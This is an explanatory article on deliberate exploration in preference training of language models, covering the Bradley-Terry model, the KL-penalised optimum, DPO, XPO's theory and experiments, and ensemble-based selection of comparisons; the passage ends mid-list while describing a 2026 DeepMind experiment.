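# Deliberate exploration in preference training of language models, and whether it can raise the limit on what they learn

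## How preference training works and what could limit it

A language model writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text and drawing one according to those probabilities. Developers first train it on a huge body of text, mostly from the web. After this pretraining, the model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model that was asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced the right name and then a jumble of unrelated internet text. Preference training is one of the stages that turn such a model into something people can use. Raters, who may be people or other models, choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes responses like the chosen ones more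 likely. The classic version is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The raters can only choose between responses that the model has produced. Ordinarily the model samples a few responses at random and the raters compare them. Some researchers want to pick the responses deliberately, steering the model towards those whose comparison would teach it the most. They hope that a model trained this way could rise above the quality of the data it started from. Others think that the starting model sets the limit however one samples from it, or that the limit comes from the errors of whoever judges the responses.

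### From a choice to a trained model

OpenAI's InstructGPT is still the standard example used to explain preference training. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts, which gave them a starting model. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

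The researchers used those choices to train a reward model, a language model altered to take a prompt and a response and output a single number. In the last step, the language model wrote responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them without any human judgment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Turning choices into numbers requires some assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a hidden reward r and the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

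P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

With a gap of 0, either response is equally likely to be chosen. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring one is chosen 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. A score has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to all of them changes nothing.

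### What the KL penalty does to a rare response

If the language model simply chased the highest score, it could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from the starting model. The training objective is

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where the KL divergence is the average, over the new model's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become. A large β keeps the model close to where it began and a small β lets it roam. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it holds the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

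This objective has an exact solution. Write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of a response y to a given prompt. The best policy, meaning the best assignment of probabilities to responses, is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes a few lines. Both terms of the objective are averages over the new model's responses, so they combine into the average of r − β log(π/π₀). Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π / (π₀ exp(r/β))). Apart from a constant, that is the KL divergence between the new model and the distribution π* above, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are the same.

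So training, if it worked perfectly, would multiply each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescale. That factor can be very large. Suppose that the starting model gives an excellent response with probability one in a million, and that all other responses have the same reward, which is 1 lower. At β = 0.1 the factor is exp(10), about 22,000, and the excellent response has a probability of about 2% under the optimal policy. At β = 0.05 the factor is exp(20), about 485 million, and the probability is more than 99%. The change is so sharp because making a one-in-a-million response nearly certain requires a KL divergence of about 13.8, which is multiplied by β to give the penalty. The penalty is 1.38 at β = 0.1, which exceeds the reward gain of 1, but only 0.69 at β = 0.05.

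(Any particular paragraph of text has a tiny probability, far below one in a million, simply because there are so many ways to word it. It is better to read "response" here as a kind of response, say every answer that uses a certain idea for a proof. The arithmetic is the same as long as all of them have the same reward.)

In practice, β can be even smaller. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives about 0.01 to 0.02 as the best range reported for InstructGPT. At 0.02, a reward advantage of 1 would be enough for the optimal policy to give half its probability to a response that the starting model produces once in five sextillion tries.

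Nobody will see that response by sampling, and even a one-in-a-million response is too rare to find for most purposes. In a labelling effort the size of InstructGPT's, with 33,000 prompts and nine responses to each, the expected number of excellent answers this rare would be about 0.3, even if every prompt had one. The raters would probably never meet one, so no label would show that such answers are better. The reward model might still score them higher by generalising from other comparisons, but reinforcement learning reinforces only what the language model samples, and it would almost never sample them. The formula describes the end point of training for a known reward, but doesn't cover how to learn that reward.

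### Doing without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same solution backwards. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward can be read off from the policy:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Z is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, and in the gap Z cancels. That leaves a loss with nothing in it but the probabilities that the two language models give to the chosen and the rejected response:

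loss = −log σ( β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) )

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the same curve as before. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the strongest push on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO spread widely because it needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It still has a reward, implicit in the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and that reward can be wrong in the same ways as an explicit one.

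The loss also doesn't fix the probability of either response, only the gap between the two. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the rejected response's falling further. The lost probability must go to other responses, possibly ones that no rater has compared.

### Where the comparisons come from

Basic DPO is offline, meaning that the model trains on a fixed set of preference labels collected once. The responses in that set may come from an earlier version of the model or from different models. Lambert reports that several comparisons found that offline methods perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning, and the stale responses are one of the main proposed explanations.

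The alternative is to keep collecting preference labels during training. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced online DPO, in which the current model produces two responses, another language model picks the better one, and the current model trains on the result before producing the next pair. Iterative training is a compromise that reduces the computation spent on updating a large model. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) takes this approach, collecting a large batch of labels between updates.

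Classic RLHF fits neither description neatly, because the responses are new at every step while the preferences behind the reward model usually come from a fixed source. *D2PO* (2024) points this out and proposes refreshing the labels during training. As the language model changes, the text that the reward model scores becomes less like the text it learned from. InstructGPT was mostly trained this way. Ouyang and colleagues say that the labelling and training can be repeated indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from models trained only to imitate demonstrations.

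Online training does not by itself encourage a model to explore. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) and *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) call exploration passive when responses come straight from the current model and its own randomness is the only source of novelty. Passive exploration can still help a model reach an excellent answer that it initially gives only one time in a million. If raters prefer answers that are partway there, training makes those more common, and the excellent answer may then become less rare. If the partway answers look no better to raters than the rest, training does not move the model towards the excellent one, which stays as rare as before.

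One way to explore deliberately is to add an exploration bonus, a term in the training objective that favours responses the model has seldom tried. The bonus usually rests on optimism, the principle of treating an uncertain response as good until a comparison shows otherwise. Another way is to choose which pairs of responses to compare. Li and Yan describe the whole problem as deciding which comparisons to request so that uncertainty about the rewards shrinks fastest, and the choice of the second response matters as much as the choice of the first. Comparing a promising new answer with a very poor one wastes the label, because the result is predictable.

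### Four things that "ceiling" can mean

People who argue about whether exploration can raise the limit on what models learn from preference training may mean any of four limits, and a method that raises one may not change the others.

The oldest worry is that a model trained only to imitate written answers will not become much better than the people who wrote them. Preference training loosens this limit, since raters can prefer answers they could not have written. In the InstructGPT study, labellers preferred the final model's output to that of the imitation-only model about 73% of the time. That result shows that the model improved on its imitation stage, but not that it surpassed the people who wrote the demonstrations. The limit matters much less now because, according to Lambert, answers from strong models have largely replaced human-written ones at the imitation stage, except for some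 of the hardest reasoning problems.

A tighter limit may lie in what the starting model can produce. The solution above multiplies starting probabilities, so a response with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models give almost any text some probability, so in practice the limit depends on coverage, which is how much probability the starting model already gives to the responses that the best policy would produce. Xie and colleagues hold that offline methods cannot get beyond behaviour that the starting model and the preference data already support well. Deliberate exploration is aimed directly at this limit. Lambert compares the pretrained model to the chassis of a racing car, which a team improves over the season but does not replace. He thinks this comparison probably holds only for light training and fits today's compute-heavy frontier models less well.

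Preference training can also be limited by the reward model's accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model predicted the choices of the labellers it had learned from 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70% of the time. Both figures are for the kind of response it had trained on. For unfamiliar responses it has to extrapolate, and the factor exp(r/β) applies equally to real and mistaken advantages. At β = 0.05, overrating a worthless response by 1 multiplies its probability by 485 million, as a real advantage of 1 would. Overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, starts from errors like this. Exploration seeks out the unfamiliar responses on which such errors are most likely, although a new label on one of them can also correct the error.

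Preference training is also limited by what raters can recognise as good. The Bradley-Terry model recovers raters' preferences, which match quality only as far as raters can judge it. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but agreement is a poor measure of accuracy, because two raters can share a mistake or differ over a matter of taste where neither is wrong. The hope of training a model past human ability rests on answers being easier to judge than to write. Xie and colleagues give the example of proofs and programs, which are often much easier to check than to produce. But if exploration turns up a correct proof of a new kind and raters cannot tell it from a flawed one, they will choose between the two at random. The reward gap will then be zero, and the model will learn nothing from having found the correct proof. If the flawed proof reads more smoothly,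 raters will favour it, and collecting more labels will only reinforce the reward model's error.

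## The argument that exploration can take a model past its starting data

People who expect preference training to take a model beyond its starting data argue from the difference between judging and writing. If raters can recognise when an answer is better than any they could write, a model trained on enough of their choices might write better than anyone whose text it learned from.

### One ingenious idea among millions

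In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) make the argument with a thought experiment. Suppose a pretrained model extrapolates from its training data to generate millions or billions of ideas, and one of them is ingenious. Perhaps no human would have come up with it, but training can still single it out with enough feedback from raters. The model then extrapolates from that idea to new ones, raters judge those, and the model keeps advancing as the process repeats. They conclude that enough feedback should enable a model to write things that no human could. They ask whether collecting that feedback will take months, years or decades, and suggest that exploration could bring the result forward by "perhaps decades".

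Xie and colleagues share this hope. They think a model could gradually surpass human ability by repeatedly producing proposals and learning from labels on them, but they regard the number of labels as a major barrier.

Developers at Meta reached a similar view through practice. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company's report on a family of open models, many of the team initially preferred training on written demonstrations but came to see two problems with it. Even skilled annotators write unevenly, so a model that imitates them also learns their poor answers. And imitation cannot take the model past the best annotators. Asking annotators to compare the model's answers eases the first problem because people choose more consistently than they write. It might remove the second because the model can write in ways that even the best annotators would not, and annotators can still tell which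 of two such answers is better. The report compares this with art, where people can criticise a painting they could not have painted.

Llama 2 gives much better evidence for the first of those benefits. Its plot of successive model versions shows the worst answers gradually disappearing, which would raise average quality even if no answer surpassed the best annotator's. The paper cites outside studies in which language models beat human annotators at certain tasks, but it only proposes that preference training was the cause.

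### What the argument assumes

Dwaracherla and colleagues call superhuman results only "plausible", on the grounds that judging is easier than writing. They support this with an analogy to NP-complete problems, such as finding a tour of many cities that is shorter than a given length. Anyone can quickly check a proposed tour, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. The analogy suits proofs and programs that a machine can check. It suits essays and business plans less well, because there is no agreed definition of a correct one, and experiments would have to show whether raters can recognise better ones. Quick checking also doesn't help much when there are too many candidates to try, as with a lock that has a billion combinations.

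The argument also assumes that the ingenious idea is somewhere among the candidates. Dwaracherla and colleagues introduce the idea with the word "suppose", and they give no reason to put its odds at one in a million rather than one in 10³⁰. A developer can sample a million responses to an important prompt, but not 10³⁰. The thought experiment therefore assumes that the starting model already has fair coverage. Dwaracherla and colleagues use exploration to choose which of the sampled candidates to show to raters. In their experiment, they chose among 100 candidates per prompt from a language model that they never updated. Xie and colleagues have the more ambitious aim of using exploration to change the model so that it produces candidates it would otherwise almost never produce.

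The next step is to identify the good idea from preference labels. A knockout tournament among a million ideas takes 999,999 comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one idea. That figure covers only a single prompt and assumes raters never make a mistake, so having people label every comparison would be too expensive. A reward model therefore has to rank most of the ideas by generalising from a small number of labelled pairs, but an ingenious idea is probably unlike anything in those pairs.

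*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) calls efficient exploration a "cornerstone on the path to safe artificial superintelligence". The group, at Google DeepMind, trained a nine-billion-parameter model on fewer than 20,000 labels and matched the result of offline training on 200,000. A larger model simulated the raters. The offline method took all its responses from the starting model, so the tenfold reduction in labels reflects the ordinary benefit of training online as well as the benefit of exploration. The group also projects a thousandfold reduction, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. This is a long extrapolation, because the experiments used at most 200,000 labels, and a million is five times that number and a billion 5,000 times.

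Reaching the same quality with fewer labels is different from reaching a quality that was unattainable with any number of labels. In practice, a limited budget can remove that difference. If a developer can afford a million labels and passive exploration would need a billion to reach a given quality, the developer can't reach it with passive exploration.

The best-supported step in the argument is that training can make a rare answer common once the reward is known. This follows from the exact solution in the previous section if the reward is correct, β is small enough and training finds the optimum.

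Finally, the process has to repeat, and the argument is persuasive mainly because of this. Suppose that an excellent answer lies ten steps beyond what the starting model usually writes, and that a model that has learned one step has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the next. If the starting model had to take all ten steps at once, and the odds multiplied, it would succeed once in 10⁶⁰ tries. A model that learns each step before attempting the next needs about ten million samples in total. A believer in exploration can therefore accept that the starting model almost never produces the final answer, because that model only has to produce the first step.

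That reply requires raters to see each step as an improvement, and learning one step to make the model much more likely to take the next. Dwaracherla and colleagues discuss the repetition in a single sentence and assume it works. Deliberate exploration would matter most where a step is too rare for passive exploration to find by chance, and Xie and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

### When chance never turns up the better response

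Their result, Proposition 2.1, needs only one prompt and two possible responses. Response A has a reward of 1 and response B has a reward of ½. The starting model gives A a probability of

ε = exp(−1/(8β))

and gives B the rest. In each round, online DPO labels one new pair and refits the model to all the pairs so far.

Most rounds produce B twice, and a rater who compares B with itself provides no information. On such pairs, the gap inside the DPO loss is zero for every model, so every model has the same loss, log 2, and training leaves the starting model unchanged. The next round then samples from the same model, with the same small chance of producing A.

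The chance that a round produces B twice is (1 − ε)², which is at least 1 − 2ε. A therefore takes about 1/(2ε) rounds to appear on average. This equals ½·exp(1/(8β)), which grows very quickly as β falls. There is roughly a 37% chance that A never appears in that many rounds of online DPO. Xie and colleagues need only a constant probability for the proposition, and their published proof uses a quarter.

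| β | Starting probability of A | Rounds, ½·exp(1/(8β)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 12 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 518 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 134,000 |

Throughout this time, the model misses a large improvement. A model that always gave A would have a reward of 1 and a KL penalty of β × log(1/ε), which is exactly 1/8, for a total of 0.875, compared with about 0.5 for the starting model. Xie and colleagues prove a shortfall of at least 1/8 for every β below about 0.087.

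Learning is slower at small β in the table because the example makes A rarer as β shrinks. A weaker penalty makes it worthwhile to move towards rarer responses, which take longer to find. A could be much rarer than in the example and still be worth learning. If it started at probability exp(−3/(8β)), a model that always gave it would still gain about 1/8, but at β = 0.02 the wait would be about 70 million rounds instead of 259.

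A sceptic could object that nobody should pay a rater to compare a response with itself. Dwaracherla and colleagues' version of passive exploration avoids this by resampling the second response until it differs from the first. With only two possible responses, A and B, that rule would pair them in the first round. At β = 0.02, this would take hundreds of samples but only one label.

The version that Xie and colleagues published at ICLR in 2025 adds a result, Proposition E.1, that holds even under this rule. Its example has K possible responses, one with a reward of 1 and the rest with a reward of 0. For any starting model, the example puts the reward on the model's least likely response, which has a probability of at most 1/K. Here raters usually compare two different responses, but both have a reward of 0, so the choice between them is random and gives no information about the good one.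 Online DPO can spend K/2 rounds on such comparisons. K can be as large as exp(1/(8β)), which gives the same 259 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01.

Both examples leave out things that help passive exploration in practice. No response is partway to the best one, so the model can't improve in steps, and it can't learn from other prompts. If A stood for a habit that improves answers everywhere, such as checking a calculation before giving the result, 259 comparisons spread over thousands of prompts would be a trivial number. The propositions establish that passive exploration can fail, and roughly how badly, when an improvement is rare and isolated, but not how often the improvements that developers want are like that.

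### How exploratory preference optimisation works

Xie and colleagues' remedy is exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), which they describe as a one-line change to online DPO. Each round works as follows.

1. Take a prompt and sample one response from the current model and one from the starting model.
2. Ask a rater which is better, and add the pair to the labels collected so far.
3. Fit a new model by minimising the DPO loss on all the labels plus an extra term, α × the sum of log π(y₀), where the y₀ are the responses that the starting model has supplied.
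4. Use the new model in the next round.

At the end, the developer keeps the best of the models, which can be chosen using validation data. The number α sets the strength of the exploration bonus, and at α = 0 the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

Because the fit minimises the extra term, it lowers the probability of the starting model's responses. That may look like a crude way to explore. A response loses probability simply because the starting model wrote it, even if it was good. To see why this amounts to optimism, take the formula that links the reward to the best policy and rearrange it:

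β log π*(y) = β log π₀(y) + r(y) − β log Z

The last quantity, β log Z, has a useful meaning. It is the highest value that the training objective can reach, the average reward minus the KL penalty under the best policy. (Rearranging again gives r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) = β log Z for every response, so the average is β log Z as well.)

Any candidate model can be treated as the best policy for some set of rewards. Its probabilities then imply both the gaps between rewards and a value for β log Z. The labels constrain the gaps. If two candidates fit the labels equally well, but one gives the starting model's familiar responses a lower probability, the formula implies a higher β log Z for that candidate, and therefore better responses elsewhere. The extra term favours this candidate. So among the models that fit the labels reasonably well, XPO selects the one under which the most reward is available.

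This kind of optimism is useful whether or not the better responses exist. If they do, the model starts to produce them. If they don't, the model produces disappointing responses, raters reject them, and their labels rule out that particular mistake.

In the example with two responses, let β = 0.02, and let training choose between only two models, the starting model and the best policy, as Xie and colleagues do in their proof. The first round will almost certainly compare B with B, so the DPO loss is the same for both models. The starting model gives B a log-probability of about −0.002, while the best policy gives it about −18.75. Any positive α therefore breaks the tie in favour of the best policy, which produces A almost every time, so the second round already compares A with B. Online DPO took about 259 rounds to reach that comparison.

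A rater will choose A only 62% of the time, since the rewards differ by ½. A label against A may return the fit to the starting model for a while. But each further round adds 18.75α in favour of trying A again, so XPO goes back to it.

If A were actually worse than B by ½, each label would count, on average, about 0.09 against the model that favours A. The labels would eventually outweigh the bonus if α were below about 0.005. With a larger α, XPO would keep producing A regardless of the labels. The guarantee below therefore uses an α that shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

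This also explains why one response in each pair comes from the starting model. If both came from the current model, every pair after the switch would compare A with A, and the labels would provide no evidence of whether the switch was a mistake. Xie and colleagues warn that taking both responses from the current model can make the method fail to explore when β is small, even if the starting model has good coverage. The second response could come from any fixed model or from certain mixtures of earlier models.

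### What Xie and colleagues prove about XPO

Theorem 3.1 is a bound on the shortfall, the difference between the best achievable value of the training objective and the value that XPO's chosen model achieves. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall after T rounds is at most a constant times

(V + R) × exp(2R) × √( C × log(N·T/δ) × log²(T) / T )

R is the range of the rewards, and N is the number of models that training could produce, which the theorem takes to be finite for simplicity. V limits how far any of those models can depart from the starting model, so that no response's log-probability changes by more than V/β. Ignoring the logarithms, the shortfall is proportional to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

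The coverability coefficient, C, replaces the starting model's coverage. For one prompt, C is the sum, over all possible responses, of the highest probability that any of the N models gives each response. If training can produce only two models, C is at most 2, however rare the best response was under the starting model. The corresponding figure for passive methods depends on how much more probable a response can become than it was under the starting model, and it can be as large as exp(V/β). Xie and colleagues' bound has no such exponential dependence on 1/β. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes C as best-case coverage and contrasts it with the starting model's coverage, which may be poor.

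The theorem has several conditions:

- The best policy is one of the N models, so the network can represent it.
- Raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with rewards that reflect what the designers want. XPO will find answers that raters wrongly favour just as efficiently as good ones.
- Each round finds the exact minimum of the new loss. The bonus makes the loss non-convex, which means that ordinary training may settle on a solution that is not the best one, and Xie and colleagues expect this to get harder as β approaches zero.
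- The developer chooses α using C, which nobody knows for a real language model.

C matters more than the short formula suggests. In the examples where passive exploration fails, C is small because training can produce only the starting model and the best policy. Rejecting the starting model therefore leaves only the best policy, so the assumption removes the difficult part of the search. Suppose instead that training could produce K different models, each of which always gives a different response. C would be K, and the bound on the number of labels XPO needs would grow in proportion to K. No algorithm could do much better, since nothing would indicate which untried response was the good one. Optimism moves a model away from familiar responses, but only the way the model generalises can direct it towards good ones. Xie and colleagues point out that C can be far smaller than the number of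 responses when the possible models resemble one another, but they don't estimate C for an actual language model.

A method that needs few labels could still need an impossible amount of computation to sample from the model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* mentions a proof that coverage sets a minimum on how many times an algorithm must sample.

The factor exp(2R) is another weakness. Since the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the number of labels in the bound grows with exp(4R), which is about 55 for a reward range of 1 and about 163,000 for a range of 3. The factor comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. When one response is far better than the other, it wins nearly every time, so it is hard to tell from the labels whether its advantage is large or very large. Such lopsided pairs become more common as the model improves, because every new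 response is compared with one from the weak starting model.

Xie and colleagues called this dependence intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model and noted that all earlier guarantees had it. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) removed it a year later, with a guarantee that grows only polynomially with the range. Its method bases the bonus on the probability of winning a comparison instead of on the reward, and periodically replaces the model that supplies the second response.

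The original theorem assumes one pair per round, but developers usually collect thousands of labels between updates. The ICLR version includes a guarantee for large batches, but part of its bound is proportional to V × C/T, where T still counts rounds, so larger batches do not reduce that part. If C is in the hundreds, the bound is too loose to be useful for a run with three rounds, however many labels developers collect in each.

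### The 2024 experiment

In May 2024, Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a language model over three rounds. They started from an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had already been trained on demonstrations. In each round, the model responded to a new set of about 20,000 prompts, and another model chose the better of two responses. For comparison, they ran the same procedure without the bonus, which is ordinary iterative DPO.

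They tested the resulting models on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. They also used several academic benchmarks, including GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The last row of the table shows an existing model from other researchers, who sampled eight responses to each prompt and trained on the best and worst.

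| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 23.27 | 19.2 | 77.79 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 23.68 | 20.1 | 72.10 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.14 | 18.7 | 76.57 |
| XPO, round 2 | 24.65 | 23.2 | 75.51 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |
| Best and worst of eight | 31.70 | 23.1 | 78.62 |

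XPO scored 2.0 points higher than iterative DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.3 points higher on Arena-Hard. Xie and colleagues caution that repeating a run with a different random seed can change win rates on the chat benchmarks by 3 to 4 points, so these differences could be due to chance. XPO's mathematics scores also fell less after the first round. It performed about as well as the model trained on the best and worst of eight responses, scoring lower on AlpacaEval 2 and higher on Arena-Hard, with a quarter as many sampled responses. Preference training without any bonus produced by far the largest improvement, raising the starting model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 9 to 27.

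The experiment also did not follow the theory closely. It used β = 0.1, slightly above the range that Proposition 2.1 covers. At that value, ½·exp(1/(8β)) is less than two rounds. Both responses in each pair came from the current model, which Xie and colleagues warn against. α was 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third, so the third round added no bonus and could benefit from exploration only through changes made in the earlier rounds.

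The bonus was weak even in the first round. When DPO's implicit reward is equal for both responses in a pair, the loss pushes on each response's log-probability with a weight of β/2, which is 0.05 here. If the code combined the two terms as the formula does, that push was 5,000 times as strong as the bonus. The bonus could still have had a cumulative effect because it always pushes in the same direction, but a difference of two or three points on a noisy benchmark is weak evidence that it did.

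Even a clearer win on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard would not have tested the main claim, that exploration can give a model new abilities. These benchmarks measure whether a judge prefers a model's answers, and a model can do well on them by more reliably giving good answers that the starting model gave occasionally. Testing the claim would require showing that the trained model produces good answers that the starting model almost never produces, even over a very large number of samples. Xie and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and left it out of the ICLR version, which describes its focus as "purely theoretical". Li and Yan, as well as Li and colleagues, have since questioned whether bonuses like XPO's lead a model to unfamiliar responses at all.

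## Choosing which responses to compare by measuring uncertainty

XPO changes what the language model writes, while other methods change only which of its responses the raters see. The model samples many candidates for each prompt, the developer estimates how uncertain the reward model is about every possible comparison between them, and a rater judges the pair that should be most useful for training the reward model.

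Sampling more candidates makes rare answers more likely to appear. An answer with a probability of one in a million appears among two random responses about once in 500,000 prompts, and among 100 candidates about once in 10,000. Selecting from 100 candidates can therefore show raters such an answer up to 50 times as often as passive exploration does, if the selection rule picks it out.

### Telling ignorance from a toss-up

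Suppose a reward model predicts that a rater will choose response A over response B half the time. The two responses may be equally good, or the reward model may never have trained on anything like them, and a single prediction would be the same in either case.

An ensemble reward model can distinguish comparisons that the training labels settle from those they don't. Its members are reward models that start from different random weights and train on the same labels. The members' predictions converge on the settled comparisons. On the rest, they differ because they still reflect the random starting weights.

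Suppose that four members, each equally likely to be right, give A chances of 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 of beating B. The average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.125. If a rater chooses A, Bayes' rule changes each member's weight in proportion to the chance it gave that choice, so the weights go from 25% each to 45%, 5%, 40% and 10%. The weighted prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the rater chooses B instead, it falls to 0.25. But if all four members had predicted 0.5, the weights would stay at 25% and the prediction at 0.5 whatever the rater chose, because every member would have given that choice the same chance.

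In general, a choice of A raises the average prediction by the variance divided by the average, which is 0.125/0.5 = 0.25 here. That makes the variance across members a sensible measure of how much a label would teach. (Real ensembles don't reweight their members. Developers train all of them on the new label, which moves the predictions in the same direction.)

DeepMind's researchers call their ensembles epistemic neural networks, after the statistical term for uncertainty that more data could remove. These ensembles take little computation to run because the members share one large language model and differ only in small networks on top of it. In Asghari and colleagues' 2026 experiment, 100 members added less than 5% to a nine-billion-parameter model. Each member's score included the output of a small random network that was never trained, which kept the members from becoming identical.

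Sharing one language model has a drawback. If that model represents a correct proof and a subtly flawed one in nearly the same way, every member will score them alike, and the ensemble will look confident when it is merely blind. Low disagreement is therefore weaker evidence than high disagreement. (Developers can also use disagreement for caution, by marking down responses whose scores vary between members.)

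*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking about near-ties rather than avoiding them, because they are the most ambiguous pairs. When the size of a reward gap is unknown, a close match does measure it best. The information that one label carries about the gap is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first response wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0475 for a match that one side wins 95% of the time. But the formula leaves out what earlier labels have already established, which the ensemble takes into account.

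*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) takes the opposite approach and discards pairs that are likely toss-ups. It computes the entropy of each member's prediction, which is highest, at 0.693, when the prediction is 0.5, and drops any pair whose average entropy is above 0.6. The four members in the example average 0.41, so that pair would stay. Performance fell only slightly when the filter was switched off. One reason may be that the rater was a reward model that always gives the same pair the same label, so even its label on a near-tie is never pure chance.

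### Three rules for picking a pair

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared passive exploration with three selection rules in 2024.

Boltzmann selection needs only one reward model. It draws two candidates, giving each a chance proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the candidate's reward score and τ is the temperature setting. At a temperature of 1, a response has about 2.7 times the chance of one that scores 1 point lower. At 0.1, it has about 22,000 times the chance, so the method nearly always picks the two highest-scoring responses.

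For every pair of candidate responses, Infomax computes the variance of an ensemble's predictions, then picks the pair with the largest variance. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the task is to say whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Infomax paired the answer "positive" with "Neutral", while the least informative pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment".

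Double Thompson sampling picks one member at random and takes the candidate that this member scores highest. It then does the same with another random member. If both draws produce the same candidate, it redraws the second, and after 30 failures it takes a random candidate. Except in that last case, it compares only responses that some member scores highest.

A made-up example with five candidate responses shows how much the rules can differ. The numbers are the rewards that four members assign to each response.

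| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| C | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| E | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −2 |

Boltzmann selection, using the average predictions at a low temperature, compares A with B. Every member already gives A a 55% chance of winning, so the label is uninformative. Infomax compares D with E, because some members give D a 98% chance of winning and others give it 2%. That label is informative, but no member would choose either response. It also doesn't help indirectly with C, because members are split over C whether they favour D or E. Double Thompson sampling compares A, the safe answer, with C, which might be better.

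### The 2024 study

Dwaracherla and colleagues used Gemini Nano, a small Google model, to write 100 candidate responses to each prompt, and an ensemble of ten members to choose among them. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the rater. To measure progress, they had the trained ensemble pick the best of 100 new responses and the simulated rater compare that pick with an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

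Double Thompson sampling did best. With about a tenth as many labels, it matched the performance that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Boltzmann selection was the best rule that didn't use uncertainty estimates, but it was well behind double Thompson sampling. Infomax improved quickly at first but later fell far short of double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to infomax selecting responses for how informative they are, whether or not the information is useful.

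One prompt illustrates what uncertainty estimates add. The simulated rater prefers one of two responses 57.5% of the time. With Boltzmann selection, the reward model still scored the other response higher after 40,000 labels. With double Thompson sampling, it also scored that response higher at times, but the ensemble's prediction remained uncertain and eventually became correct.

Every method's performance levelled off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the reward model's limited capacity. But in a separate check, widening a single reward model's layers from 128 units to as many as 2,048 brought no substantial improvement, although the language model underneath stayed frozen. The experiment's design also limits performance. Gemini Nano never changed, a gap that Xie and colleagues point out, so even a perfect reward model could only pick the best of its 100 responses.

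### Efficient exploration at scale

Two years later, the DeepMind group let the language model learn too. Asghari and colleagues started from a Gemma model that had trained on demonstrations, and worked through prompts in batches of 64. For each batch:

1. The current model writes 16 responses to each prompt, always drawing the next piece of text from its five likeliest options.
2. The 100 members of the ensemble predict the result of each of the 120 possible comparisons, and infomax picks a pair.
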